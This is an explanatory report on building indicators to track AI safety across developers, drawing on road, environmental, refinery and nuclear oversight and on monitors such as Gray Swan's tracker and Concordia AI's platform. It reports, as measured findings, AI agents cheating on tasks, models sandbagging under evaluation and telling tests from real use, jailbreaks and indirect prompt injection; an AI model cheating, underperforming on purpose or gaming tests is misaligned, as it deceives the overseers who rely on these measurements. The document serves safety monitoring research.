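# Indicators for tracking the state of AI safety across developers over time

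## What safety indicators measure and why a single test is not enough

A safety indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly by a fixed rule and used as a sign of how safe something is. Public authorities have long kept such figures on air pollution, industrial accidents and road traffic. Companies, researchers and governments now build them for artificial intelligence (AI) to find out whether the models developers release are becoming safer or more dangerous, and how developers compare.

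Road deaths show how an indicator works. In an invented example, a country has 600 road deaths in a year when its vehicles drive 100 billion kilometres, a rate of 6.0 deaths per billion kilometres. The next year deaths rise to 630, but traffic grows to 110 billion kilometres, so the rate falls to 5.7. The rule that the statistics office chose determines whether the public learns that more people died or that driving became safer per kilometre, so the rule is as much a part of the indicator as the number.

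The yearly rates, in date order, form a *series*. If the transport ministry compares each rate with the 8.0 it measured ten years earlier, that older rate is the *baseline*. If the ministry has decided in advance to inspect the roads of any region whose rate passes 10, 10 is a *threshold*, a value at which a reading changes category or triggers a response. Each yearbook of figures the office publishes is an *edition*. If the ministry combines the death rate with seat-belt use and vehicle inspections in one road-safety score, that score is an *index*.

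The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by statisticians at the OECD and the European Commission, describes an indicator as a quantitative or qualitative measure, derived from observed facts, that can show relative positions in a given area and, when measured regularly, the direction of change. The handbook warns that an index may hide serious failings if its makers do not disclose how they built it. Suppose a road safety index is the plain average of three scores out of 100, for deaths, seat belt use and inspections, and all three stand at 70. If the score for deaths drops to 50 a year later while the other two rise to 80, the index is still 70.

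### Three meanings of "the state of AI safety"

"The state of AI safety" can mean how models behave and what they can do, what developers do to manage risk, or what harm occurs in the world, and each of these needs its own indicators.

Models are the easiest to test directly. The testing company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of model behaviour that includes the chance that a single attack on a model's safeguards will extract help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 this chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also gives ordinary assignments to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight, and measures how often they cheat. The OpenAI model cheated in 0.8% of runs and the Google model in 8.0%.

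Those indicators measure behaviour, while other tests measure abilities, such as finding flaws in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from over 100 experts, distinguishes *capabilities* (what a model can do) from *propensities* (how it tends to behave). The distinction matters because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, proof that a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. Much also depends on the permissions and tools the system has in use, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

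Some indicators assess developers' practices using the documents they publish. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025. These frameworks set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores such frameworks in percentages. One framework scored 43% for how it would monitor whether safeguards stay strong enough, partly because the company seemed to check their effectiveness only to draft a report, with no continuous follow-up. These scores assess written plans, and a company may do more or less than its plan says. The AI Safety Index also grades developers' practices.

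The data are thinnest on harm. Bengio and colleagues find that criminals' use of AI-generated content for scams, blackmail and sexual abuse is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. In their conclusion, they extend this finding to most AI risks. The evidence on fake content comes largely from databases of individual incidents, and embarrassment often keeps fraud victims from reporting. One exception is a survey of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries, in which 2.2% of respondents said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Like the road-death rate, that figure has a denominator, which a simple count of incidents lacks. Such a count can rise either because harm has spread or because more people have started to report it.

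A model's behavior, its developer's safety practices and the resulting harm can move in opposite directions. Suppose a chatbot complies with 4% of requests for help with fraud, in a year when users make a million such requests. Its developer then releases a successor that complies with only 1%. In the same year, the developer cuts outside testing before release from six weeks to two, and the product becomes so popular that fraudsters make ten million requests. The new model fails a quarter as often, but the developer's practices are worse and the chatbot has helped with 100,000 requests, up from 40,000. If a constant share of that help ends in actual fraud, there are two and a half times as many victims. A report could correctly say that safety had improved or declined that year, depending on which of the three it measured.

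### Evaluating one release and monitoring many

An evaluation of a single release assesses one model on one date, usually to decide whether the developer should release it and with what safeguards. Evaluators can, and often should, tailor their work to that model. Bengio and colleagues count this among the strengths of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and can adapt their attacks to the system. But this flexibility makes it harder to monitor safety over time. If the attacks differ from model to model, nobody can tell whether a fall in successful attacks comes from safer models or weaker attackers.

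Monitoring detects change by repeating a measurement, so it needs the same rule each time and a known sample of models. Suppose a monitor tests four models whose failure rates are 2%, 2%, 4% and 4%, an average of 3%. For its next edition, it adds four cheap models that each fail 11% of the time. The average rises to 7%, even though the original four models have not changed. Concordia AI's risk monitor, which tests models from many developers by one method, has to choose its sample for every edition. In December 2026, Gray Swan's tracker covered 54 models on its chemical-weapons test and 20 on its cheating test, so the overall averages for the two tests describe different groups of models.

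Measurement rules eventually change, so monitoring also needs a record of every change of method. Gray Swan, for example, keeps a public changelog. Its entry for December 2, 2026 covers results on version 2.0 of a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) for indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. A reader who did not know about the new version could mistake a difference between tests for a difference between models. Engineers also use "monitoring" to mean watching one deployed system for faults or misuse, which is a separate activity.

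### Validity, reliability and comparability

An indicator is *valid* if it measures what it is meant to measure, and *reliable* if repeating the measurement would give the same reading. It is *comparable* if the same reading means the same thing for different dates or developers.

Indicators tend to lose validity between the idea and the number. Vértesy (2018), in *Step 1 & 2 Frameworks and Indicators*, training material from the European Commission's research centre, divides this process into concept, definition, measurement and indicator, and asks the indicator's builder to account for the information lost along the way. In Gray Swan's chemical-weapons test, the concept might be resistance to misuse. The definition narrows this to refusing help under attack, the measurement is a set of attacks, and the indicator is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This indicator doesn't account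 for repeated attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 1.4% chance of success, someone who tried fifty times would get through with probability 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure will differ, but a 1.4% success rate per attempt does not show that a model is safe against a determined attacker.

The reliability of a test result depends partly on the number of prompts. When a model fails a share *p* of *n* independent test prompts, the standard error of the result is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For a 5% failure rate on 100 prompts, that is 2.2 percentage points, so a repeat with fresh prompts could easily give 3% or 7%. A reported fall from 7% to 5% would therefore be very weak evidence of improvement. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error shrinks to 0.2 points.

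Adding prompts to a test does not help when raters disagree. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) draws on interviews with a small sample of five safety benchmark developers from universities and industry. They said that it is hard to reach satisfactory agreement between raters, and that it is unclear how to handle threats to external validity (whether a result holds outside the test). Red-teaming results vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use, and Bengio and colleagues cite research casting doubt on whether the method yields reproducible results at all.

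A reliable test can still be invalid. A model that has memorised the answers will score well every time.

Two figures are easiest to compare wrongly when they look alike. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, report that the best systems of the time completed half of the software tasks that take a person just over two hours. For an 80% success rate, the task length at that time was only 25 minutes. Someone who compared the 25 minutes with a later two-hour figure, without noticing that the success rate had changed from 80% to 50%, would wrongly infer a fivefold gain.

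### The evaluation gap

Across the field, performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Bengio and colleagues call this failure of validity the *evaluation gap* and trace it to three limitations.

Many benchmarks do not measure the intended ability. A model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, or it may have seen the question in its training data, a problem known as data contamination. Benchmark scores are also poor predictors of how models behave with real users. In one study, language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models. No test before release can anticipate every way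 a model might fail. For example, researchers have bypassed safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Test results can overstate or understate what a model can do in real use. Tests of useful skills tend to overstate it. In another study, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Tests of dangerous skills may understate it, since models in experiments have sometimes performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. If the gap between tests and real use stayed the same size, test results would still show trends correctly, but there is reason to doubt that it does. Bengio and colleagues report that, since their first edition in January 2025, it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. A falling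 rate of bad behaviour could then mean that models are safer or that they recognise the test more often.

### A moving object and an interested party

People who track AI safety lack three advantages that road statisticians have. Road statisticians return to much the same roads each year, count deaths in much the same way and do not have to ask car makers for the figures.

Developers release new models every few months, so a series of test results for one developer covers different models. Gray Swan dated five reports on new models, from two developers, between November 10 and 18, 2026, and the next result after GPT-6.2 Astra's will be for another model. A single model's performance can also rise after release when it gets more computing power to work through an answer. Annual reporting is poorly suited to tracking these changes. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview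 with the chair of the International AI Safety Report, the report's team justified an interim update in October 2025 by arguing that the field was advancing "far too fast for a single annual report". The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, issued in July 2026, warns that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may find that the moment to act has passed.

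Tests also become less useful over time. Their questions end up in training data, and scores approach the maximum until a test no longer distinguishes one model from another, which is called saturation. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to slow their spread into training data, but outsiders therefore cannot inspect them.

Finally, developers control much of the data needed to assess them. They know what they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that they keep much of this private, partly for legitimate reasons such as security and intellectual property. Monitoring only public releases will also miss the more capable systems that leading companies have internally. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies a lack of real-time indicators that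 could give early warning of rapid capability gains and leaves open what minimal set of capability indicators developers should report.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics for how far AI is automating AI research. Several of them need information from inside the company, including how researchers divide their time, how far staff use AI in high-stakes decisions, and what permissions AI systems hold. Staff surveys are among the easiest to start with, but self-reports can mislead even when everyone is honest. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, software developers believed that AI was making them more productive, but it slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex tasks, so an indicator based on those beliefs would have shown a gain instead of a loss.

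## Choosing what to measure: methods from environmental reporting and industrial safety

Anyone monitoring AI safety could collect hundreds of figures, most of little use. Environmental agencies faced the same problem around 1990, and the chemical and nuclear industries have faced it since. They worked out ways to choose a small set of indicators and to decide in advance how to respond when a reading changes.

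### Pressure, state and response

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, began work on environmental indicators in 1989, partly to review how well each member managed its environment. The OECD (1993) sorted indicators into three categories. *Pressures* are the burdens that human activities place on the environment, such as emissions. *State* is the condition of the environment itself, including air and water quality and the quantity of natural resources. *Responses* are what society does to prevent or repair the damage.

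For a lake that receives fertiliser from nearby farms, the tonnes of phosphorus that wash in each year are a pressure, the concentration in the water is the state, and the share of farmland under fertiliser limits is a response. These categories follow the order of cause and effect, which helps a monitor find where a policy fails. If the limits cover 90% of farmland and the runoff has not fallen, the limits are not working. If the runoff has fallen but the water is no cleaner, the limits may be working while old phosphorus in the lake bed keeps the concentration up.

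Pressures usually change before the state does, so they give earlier warning. They are also cheaper to measure, and the OECD notes that countries often measure them instead of the state. This works only while the link between pressures and the state stays the same.

European statisticians later used five categories: driving forces, pressures, state, impacts and responses (DPSIR). *Frameworks of Environmental Statistics and Indicators*, a United Nations presentation (Shah, 2004), attributes this version to Eurostat (the EU's statistical office) and the European Environment Agency. *Driving forces* are the economic and social activities behind the pressures, such as the growth of dairy farming around the lake. *Impacts* are the damage caused by a changed state, such as dead fish or sick swimmers. The OECD had classed background activities as "indirect pressures" and had no separate category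 for damage. A more recent OECD report still names pressure-state-response "or its variants" as the common framework of OECD members.

Both versions look like a chain, and critics object that real causes also run in loops. The OECD acknowledged from the start that its scheme "tends to suggest linear relationships", although its diagram has an arrow running from responses back to pressures. That arrow makes the categories overlap, since a fall in greenhouse gas emissions can count as a lower pressure or as a response. The OECD advises that a response indicator should ideally reflect effort. The diagram leaves out other loops. Fertiliser limits around one lake may push dairy farming to the next valley, and someone who looked only at the first lake's indicators would record a success.

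### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers sort indicators by whether they change before or after an accident. A *lagging* indicator counts harm that has already occurred, and a *leading* indicator measures the strength of the safeguards against future harm.

The distinction was taken more seriously after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180 in March 2005. *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754* (Gomez, 2012), a presentation for the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), lists among its main findings that BP and its industry had judged the safety of their processes by personal injuries. Injuries from slips and falls off ladders are easy to count reliably, but they are not a valid indicator of process safety because they have little to do with the chance that a refinery explodes. In testimony for the American Petroleum Institute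 (API), Keim repeated an earlier panel's conclusion that excellent personal safety figures are no indication of process safety.

The board asked the industry for a standard with both leading and lagging indicators. The institute published it in 2010, and the third edition of API's *Recommended Practice 754* dates from August 2021. It has four tiers:

- **Tier 1** counts the most serious releases of material or energy. Examples are a release that kills a worker or forces neighbours to evacuate, a fire that costs the company at least $100,000, and a leak above a set quantity within an hour.
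- **Tier 2** counts lesser events, such as a fire that costs between $2,500 and $100,000.
- **Tier 3** counts occasions when something went part of the way towards an accident, for example when a safety system had to step in or a process left its safe operating limits.
- **Tier 4** measures the routine work that keeps defences sound, such as whether staff complete their training on schedule and inspect critical equipment.

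The tiers range from lagging to leading indicators, but the difference is a matter of degree. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) treats Tier 2 events as a leading indicator of Tier 1 events, because a small leak can reveal the same weak defences as a large one.

To compare sites of different sizes, companies multiply the number of events by 200,000 and divide by the hours worked, which gives roughly the number of events per 100 full-time workers per year. The rate is based on hours worked, although the danger comes from chemicals, so a plant that automates and halves its workforce will double its rate even if it leaks as often as before.

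Small event counts are a more serious problem. According to Gomez, a statistician hired by the board estimated that a refinery with 2,000 workers would have one or two Tier 1 events a year, and about 80% of US refineries had fewer than 1,000 workers. If a refinery averages 1.5 independent events a year, by chance alone it will have none in 22% of years and two or more in 44%. The statistician found that many sites could reliably detect a change in the yearly rate only if it at least doubled.

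Tiers 3 and 4 supply more data, and supply it earlier, but each company defines its own indicators for them. API (2024) considers these indicators too specific to each facility to compare across the industry, and its annual survey does not collect them. Outsiders can therefore compare companies only on figures that are late and sparse. The CSB later credited the third edition with improvements, including a requirement to weight events by severity, but companies still define their own indicators for the leading tiers.

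### The Reactor Oversight Process

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Reactor Oversight Process, plant operators report a set of indicators every quarter. The NRC gives each reading a colour that corresponds to a level of scrutiny. According to the NRC's *ROP Framework*, staff review the figures and publish most of them, while inspectors check that operators have reported accurately.

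One of the indicators is the rate of unplanned *scrams*, or rapid shutdowns of a reactor. A scram is a safety system doing its job, but frequent scrams mean that something keeps upsetting the plant. The NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone* defines the indicator as unplanned scrams, manual and automatic, per 7,000 critical hours over the previous four quarters. A reactor is *critical* when it sustains a nuclear chain reaction. The calculation is:

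rate = (unplanned scrams while critical × 7,000) ÷ hours critical

The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at 80% capacity. A reactor that was critical for 5,600 hours and had two unplanned scrams has a rate of 2.5 per 7,000 hours. A third scram would raise the rate to 3.75 and change the reactor's colour rating.

| Colour | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours | What the band calls for |
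|---|---|---|
| Green | 3.0 or fewer | Standard inspections; the operator corrects problems itself |
| White | More than 3.0, up to 6.0 | Increased regulatory response |
| Yellow | More than 6.0, up to 25.0 | Required regulatory response |
| Red | More than 25.0 | Treatment as unacceptable performance |

When an indicator falls below green, the NRC may call meetings, add inspections or require the operator to review what went wrong. If performance declines further, it can issue an order or suspend the plant's licence. The agency chooses among five levels of response based on both the indicators and its inspection findings.

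The thresholds on this scale have two meanings. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the agency set the limit of green so that about 95% of plants would fall within it, so a white reading means that a plant is unusual. The agency used computer models of reactor accidents to set the yellow and red thresholds. The yellow threshold is the scram rate that would raise the yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 100,000, and the red threshold is the rate that would raise it by 1 in 10,000. The agency believes that even in the red band, some margin remains before the public faces undue risk.

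The NRC could not tie some other indicators directly to risk data. One is the number of large unplanned changes in a reactor's power, which therefore has a white threshold, at more than 6 per 7,000 critical hours, but no yellow or red one. The agency uses this indicator as an early sign of more serious events.

The descriptions of the colours are less consistent than the numbers. The technical manual describes yellow as a significant reduction in safety margin and red as an unacceptable loss, while the NRC's public page describes yellow as a minimal reduction and red as a significant one. The same colour therefore seems less serious on the public page.

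Before relying on its indicators, the NRC also tested them against its own earlier judgements of 17 reactors, which ranged from superior performers to those on a watch list. The indicators could generally separate the best from the worst but were less effective in the middle, which suits a system built to find outliers. Some poorly rated plants had design faults and other problems for which no valid indicator existed, and the agency left those to its inspectors. For 2022, the trade publication GlobalSpec reported that 87 of 93 reactors were in the highest performance category, so the categories could not be used to rank most of them.

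### Criteria for selecting an indicator

The OECD chose its indicators by three criteria, which it kept in its later work. An indicator should be relevant to policy, which includes showing trends and having a reference value for comparison. It should be analytically sound, and its data should be measurable at reasonable cost, well documented and regularly updated. The OECD described this as an ideal that not every indicator would meet. It also warned that too many indicators make the overall situation harder to see, while a single one may leave out necessary information. Ten years later, the OECD (2003) had a core set of about 50 indicators and a much smaller set for the public.

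Industrial safety bodies add conditions that matter when the organisation being measured supplies the data. CCPS asks that different trained people get the same result when they apply an indicator to the same event, that an auditor be able to check the result, and that the indicator withstand pressure to produce a particular outcome. The NRC wanted indicators that encourage the right actions and leave enough time to correct a problem before it becomes dangerous.

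Even the scram indicator was hard to design so that it encouraged the right actions. Some industry representatives warned that operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor manually if every manual scram counted against the plant. The NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months, found that it would probably miss some scrams, and kept the original. For emergency drills, a plant can improve its success rate by holding more of them. This looked at first like a way to dilute failures, but the agency decided that it wanted plants to get the extra practice.

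These criteria rule out some tempting indicators for AI. The number of safety researchers at a developer is easy to collect, but companies can define the job as they like, and relabelling staff would raise the number without making any model safer. The share of harmful requests that a model fulfils in a fixed test is easier to compare across developers, and an outsider can check it. It is worse at encouraging the right actions, because a developer can lower the share by making the model refuse harmless requests too. A monitor would need to publish the refusal rate for harmless requests beside it.

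### Pairing a risk reading with a control reading

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts industrial methods to the most capable AI models. It starts from a *risk tolerance*, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Ideally a regulator would set it, as in aviation, where the US authority accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Developers then translate the tolerance into two kinds of indicator. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable stand-in for the risk, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, and a *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work.

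Risk indicators and control indicators come in pairs. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, and a developer that cannot manage this must pause development until it can. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The developer must then protect the model against theft to a specified security level, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Protection against theft does not stop customers from misusing the model through the developer's own service, so the framework has separate indicators of how easily users can *jailbreak* a model, or bypass its safeguards.

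Once two of the three quantities (tolerance, risk threshold and control threshold) are set, the third follows. In a simplified calculation, let *R* be the yearly probability of a defined harm without safeguards, *T* the tolerance, and *c* the share of the risk that safeguards remove. The developer stays within its tolerance if *R*(1 − *c*) ≤ *T*, so *c* must be at least 1 − *T*/*R*. If the tolerance is 1% and the risk without safeguards is 5%, safeguards must remove 80% of the risk. If the next release raises the risk without safeguards to 20%, they must remove 95%. If they still removed only 80%, the remaining risk would be 4%.

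The weak point is *R*, because no one can observe the yearly probability of a disaster that has not happened. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts to estimate it step by step, for instance by identifying the hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of success by ten percentage points. They acknowledge that such links between capability and risk remain hard to establish. The effectiveness of controls must also be estimated, because the share of single attacks that safeguards stop does not account for repeated attempts.

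### A chain of indicators for AI-assisted cyberattack

The table gives one possible set of DPSIR indicators for criminals' use of AI to break into computer systems, with rough estimates of the delays. The state box describes the computer systems under threat, as it describes the water in the lake example.

| Link | Indicator | Unit | Denominator | Data source | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
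| Driving force | Simulated break-ins that the strongest publicly available model completes | % | Break-ins attempted in a fixed test | Independent testers | Days to weeks after release |
| Pressure | Requests for help with an attack that a model fulfils | Requests per million | All requests that month | Developers' usage logs, sampled by an auditor | One to three months |
| State | Internet-facing systems with a serious known flaw still open after 30 days | % | Systems scanned | Internet-wide scans | Just over a month |
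| Impact | Organisations that suffer a damaging break-in by attackers using AI | Organisations per 10,000 per year | Organisations in a fixed survey panel | Survey, with checks by investigators | One to two years |
| Response | Trial attacks that a model's safeguards stop | % | Trial attacks made | Outside red teams | Weeks |

The driving force can serve as a key risk indicator and the response as the matching control indicator. Suppose a developer has committed that once a model completes 60% of the simulated break-ins, its safeguards must stop 95% of trial attacks. In January its new model completes 64%, and the safeguards stop 91%. The developer holds the model back, strengthens the safeguards until they stop 96%, and releases it in March. In June, an auditor who samples the logs finds that the rate of fulfilled attack requests has fallen from 8 per million to 3.

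The lower rate could mean less crime, but attackers who were refused may instead have moved to another company's model, or to one they run on their own computers, where no developer keeps logs. The rate may also have fallen because total requests grew. An AI agent can send hundreds of requests to finish one job, so if ordinary customers switch from chatting to using agents, the rate of harmful requests falls even if the number of attacks stays the same. To account for this, an auditor could report completed jobs, or the number of accounts that received help with an attack, alongside the rate per request.

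The impact indicator covers attacks using any company's model, but by the time that year's survey appears, the developer may have replaced the model twice. Victims also often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. Over several years, the survey could show whether AI-assisted break-ins were becoming more common, but could hardly show which release was responsible.

This chain also contains a loop. A model that can find a flaw for a criminal can also find it for the company that needs to fix it. A rise in the driving force could therefore worsen the pressure and improve the state at the same time, and only measuring each link separately would show the balance.

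### What survives the move from reactors to AI

The NRC had advantages that no monitor of AI has. It oversees fewer than a hundred reactors, keeps resident inspectors at every plant and, as it points out, could draw on four decades of operating experience. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that AI lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so fast. They add that most existing AI risk standards were written for narrow-purpose systems.

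The method used to set the yellow and red thresholds is the hardest to apply to AI. The NRC used results from 25 plant risk models to estimate how much a higher scram rate would increase the chance of core damage. There is no comparable model of how a score on a hacking test changes the chance of a major cyberattack. The expert estimates that Campos and colleagues propose could substitute for one for now, but a threshold based on them would deserve much less trust than the NRC's.

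A monitor could copy the green threshold by setting it so that 95% of today's models pass, but that would only show which models are worse than their competitors. The NRC also used its risk models to check that a plant at the edge of green was acceptably safe. Without such a check, models could be rated green even if the whole industry was dangerous.

A four-quarter average suits a reactor that changes little in a year. If a developer replaces its model every four months, the same average would combine results from three models. People monitoring AI safety can avoid averaging over a year because testers can attack a model thousands of times in a week, while operators would not repeatedly shut down a reactor just to collect data. Repeated testing also reduces the small-sample problem found in refinery safety data, but only for test results, because major accidents will still be too rare to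 use for comparing developers.

The methods of the older systems can be used even when the technology is changing. A monitor can define each indicator's numerator and denominator before collecting data, state what each band will trigger, and have someone other than the developer check the figures. Like the NRC, it can leave a band empty where there is no evidence for a threshold. It can also test its indicators against developers or releases with known safety problems, as the NRC did with its 17 reactors. API's experience suggests standardising at least some leading indicators from the start, before each developer has its own version.

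AI safeguards face deliberate attacks, which reactors rarely do. The closest parallel in nuclear oversight is plant security, and the NRC withholds its security indicator from the public to avoid helping attackers. Publishing details of which AI safeguards fail would carry the same danger. For the cyber chain, a monitor might publish the share of trial attacks stopped and give the methods that succeeded only to the developer and the regulator.

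## Testing models from many developers by one method

The NRC can compare reactors because every operator counts scrams by the same definition. AI developers mostly test their own models in their own ways, so a 5% result from one company may come from an easier test than an 8% result from another. Several organisations now run one set of tests on models from many companies. They have to choose the models, the tests and a way of combining the results, and each choice affects the trend they report.

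### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI built the platform because developers' self-assessments follow no common standard and one-off tests by outsiders do not track change over time.

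The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and *loss of control*, in which an AI system escapes effective human direction. In each domain, capability benchmarks measure skills and knowledge that could contribute to harm. Safety benchmarks measure how well a model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or stays honest. Concordia AI turns the results into a Capability Score and a Safety Score for each model and combines the two in a Risk Index.

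The table lists some of the benchmarks and what Concordia AI found in the first report.

| Benchmark | Type | What it tests | Result, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Capability | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Best score 88.0, up from 68.9 a year earlier |
| CyberSecEval 2, exploitation tasks | Capability | Exploiting flaws in software | Best score 91.7, up from 55.4 |
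| Cybench | Capability | Solving hacking challenges | Best score 40.0, up from 25.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Capability | Finding faults in laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench, SeqQA | Capability | Questions on DNA and protein sequences | Best score 71.5, against 79 for humans |
| SciKnowEval | Safety | Refusing harmful biology requests | 40% of models refused more than 80% of requests |
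| SOSBench-Bio | Safety | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% of requests |
| StrongREJECT | Safety | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Safety | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 |

The two biology refusal tests differ greatly in difficulty. On SciKnowEval, 35% of the models refused fewer than half of the harmful requests, while on SOSBench-Bio, 35% refused fewer than a fifth. If a monitor used SciKnowEval one year and SOSBench-Bio the next, it would report a sharp decline in safeguards even if every model stayed the same. Running both tests on every model prevents that error, but the Safety Score still depends on how much weight each test gets.

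A uniform method may understate the most that a model can do. A developer that builds tools around its own model can often get better results from it than an outsider using a standard harness (the software and settings through which a model is tested). The outsider's score is still fairer for comparing developers.

### How a risk index can rise

The simplest index that rises with capability and falls with safety multiplies the Capability Score by the share of safety that is missing. With both scores out of 100, it is:

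*R* = *C* × (1 − *S*/100)

Concordia AI's formula may differ, but this one illustrates how such an index behaves. It has the same form as the calculation of remaining risk in the previous section, except that *R* is a score rather than a probability of harm.

A hypothetical model with a Capability Score of 50 and a Safety Score of 80 has an index of 50 × 0.2 = 10. If its successor scores 75 on capability and still 80 on safety, the index rises to 15. The index would also rise to 15 if capability stayed at 50 and safety fell to 70. A regulator would want to respond differently to the two cases. In the first, safeguards that used to be adequate may no longer be, while in the second the developer has let its safeguards weaken. Readers need both scores as well as the index to tell which has happened.

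The change between two releases splits neatly into two factors:

*R*₂/*R*₁ = (*C*₂/*C*₁) × (100 − *S*₂)/(100 − *S*₁)

With capability at 75, the developer would have to raise safety from 80 to about 87 to bring the index back to 10. The formula is also very sensitive near the top of the safety scale. A fall in safety from 95 to 90 doubles the index, while a fall from 50 to 45 raises it by only 10%. If the scores are accurate, the doubling makes sense because twice as many harmful requests get through. But with a small test, much of it could be noise.

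In the first report, reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had much higher Capability Scores than other models but roughly the same Safety Scores. A multiplied index would rise in proportion to their capability, even though their safeguards were no weaker than other models'.

Other formulas can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model scores 80 for capability and 85 for safety, and another scores 10 for both. Multiplying capability by missing safety (100 minus the safety score) and dividing by 100 gives 12 for the capable model and 9 for the weak one. Averaging capability and missing safety instead gives 47.5 and 50. Multiplication is the better choice for misuse because averaging penalises the weak model for agreeing to requests that it lacks the skill to fulfil.

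Concordia AI also compares models without such a formula, using the *Risk Pareto Frontier*. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Both of the invented models above would be on it, since one is more capable and the other is less safe. The frontier therefore shows which models deserve attention, but not which of them is riskiest. In the third quarter of 2025, most of the models on it were reasoning models.

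### Record risks and low-risk families

Over the twelve months up to the first report, the highest Risk Index of any model rose by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These are changes in a *cumulative maximum*, the highest reading among all models released up to a given date, so they can never be negative.

The maximum also describes only the riskiest model. Suppose four models from one year have indices of 40, 36, 34 and 30, and four from the next have 52, 20, 18 and 14. The maximum rises by 30%, while the average falls from 35 to 26. An attacker who can choose any model will care about the maximum, but judging whether most developers are becoming more careful requires the average or, better, the series for each developer.

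The maximum score also tends to rise as a monitor adds models. If scores were random and spread evenly between 0 and 100, the expected maximum would be 80 for four models and 95 for nineteen. If a year's new models were as numerous as all the earlier ones and no different in risk, they would still have an even chance of setting a new record in any one domain. Records in all four domains would be less likely, but not by much if the same few models tend to score high in every domain. The size of the increases is therefore better evidence of growing risk than the setting of new records.

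The percentages are also hard to compare across domains without the underlying scores. An index that rises from 20 to 30 gains 50%, and one that rises from 60 to 70 gains 17%, but both gain 10 points. Readers therefore can't conclude from the percentages alone that loss of control worsened about three times as much as chemical risk.

Risk indices followed different paths across developers' model families. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models kept low indices in all four domains. The indices for models from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, rose and then fell in the cyber, biological and chemical domains. The index rose sharply for xAI's Grok in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan in biological risks. The records therefore do not mean that every developer was releasing riskier models. Capability alone cannot explain the records either, because the GPT and Claude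 families included some of the most capable models and still had low indices.

Jailbreak resistance helps explain the difference. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on StrongREJECT, and a fifth of all models scored below 60. Chemical safeguards hardly improved over the year. On SOSBench's chemistry questions, 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests and 25% refused fewer than 40%.

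Concordia AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were broadly similar to closed ones in capability and safety, though the strongest models were mostly closed. The Safety Score is less informative for open-weight models because users can retrain them to stop refusing. An open-weight model and a closed model with the same Risk Index can therefore pose different risks once criminals have had a few weeks to modify the open-weight one.

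Loss of control is the hardest of the four domains to measure. A refusal test resembles real misuse because both involve sending a model harmful requests. Loss of control has no comparable everyday event, so Concordia AI uses honesty as an early warning sign, reasoning that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. On the honesty benchmark MASK, 30% of models scored below 50, which is a poor result, but nobody has established how much a low score raises the chance that people lose control of a system. The 50% rise in this domain is the largest of the four, but it probably has the weakest link to actual harm.

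### Splitting trends and a new version

In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the platform's report for the first quarter of that year. The report's main finding was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

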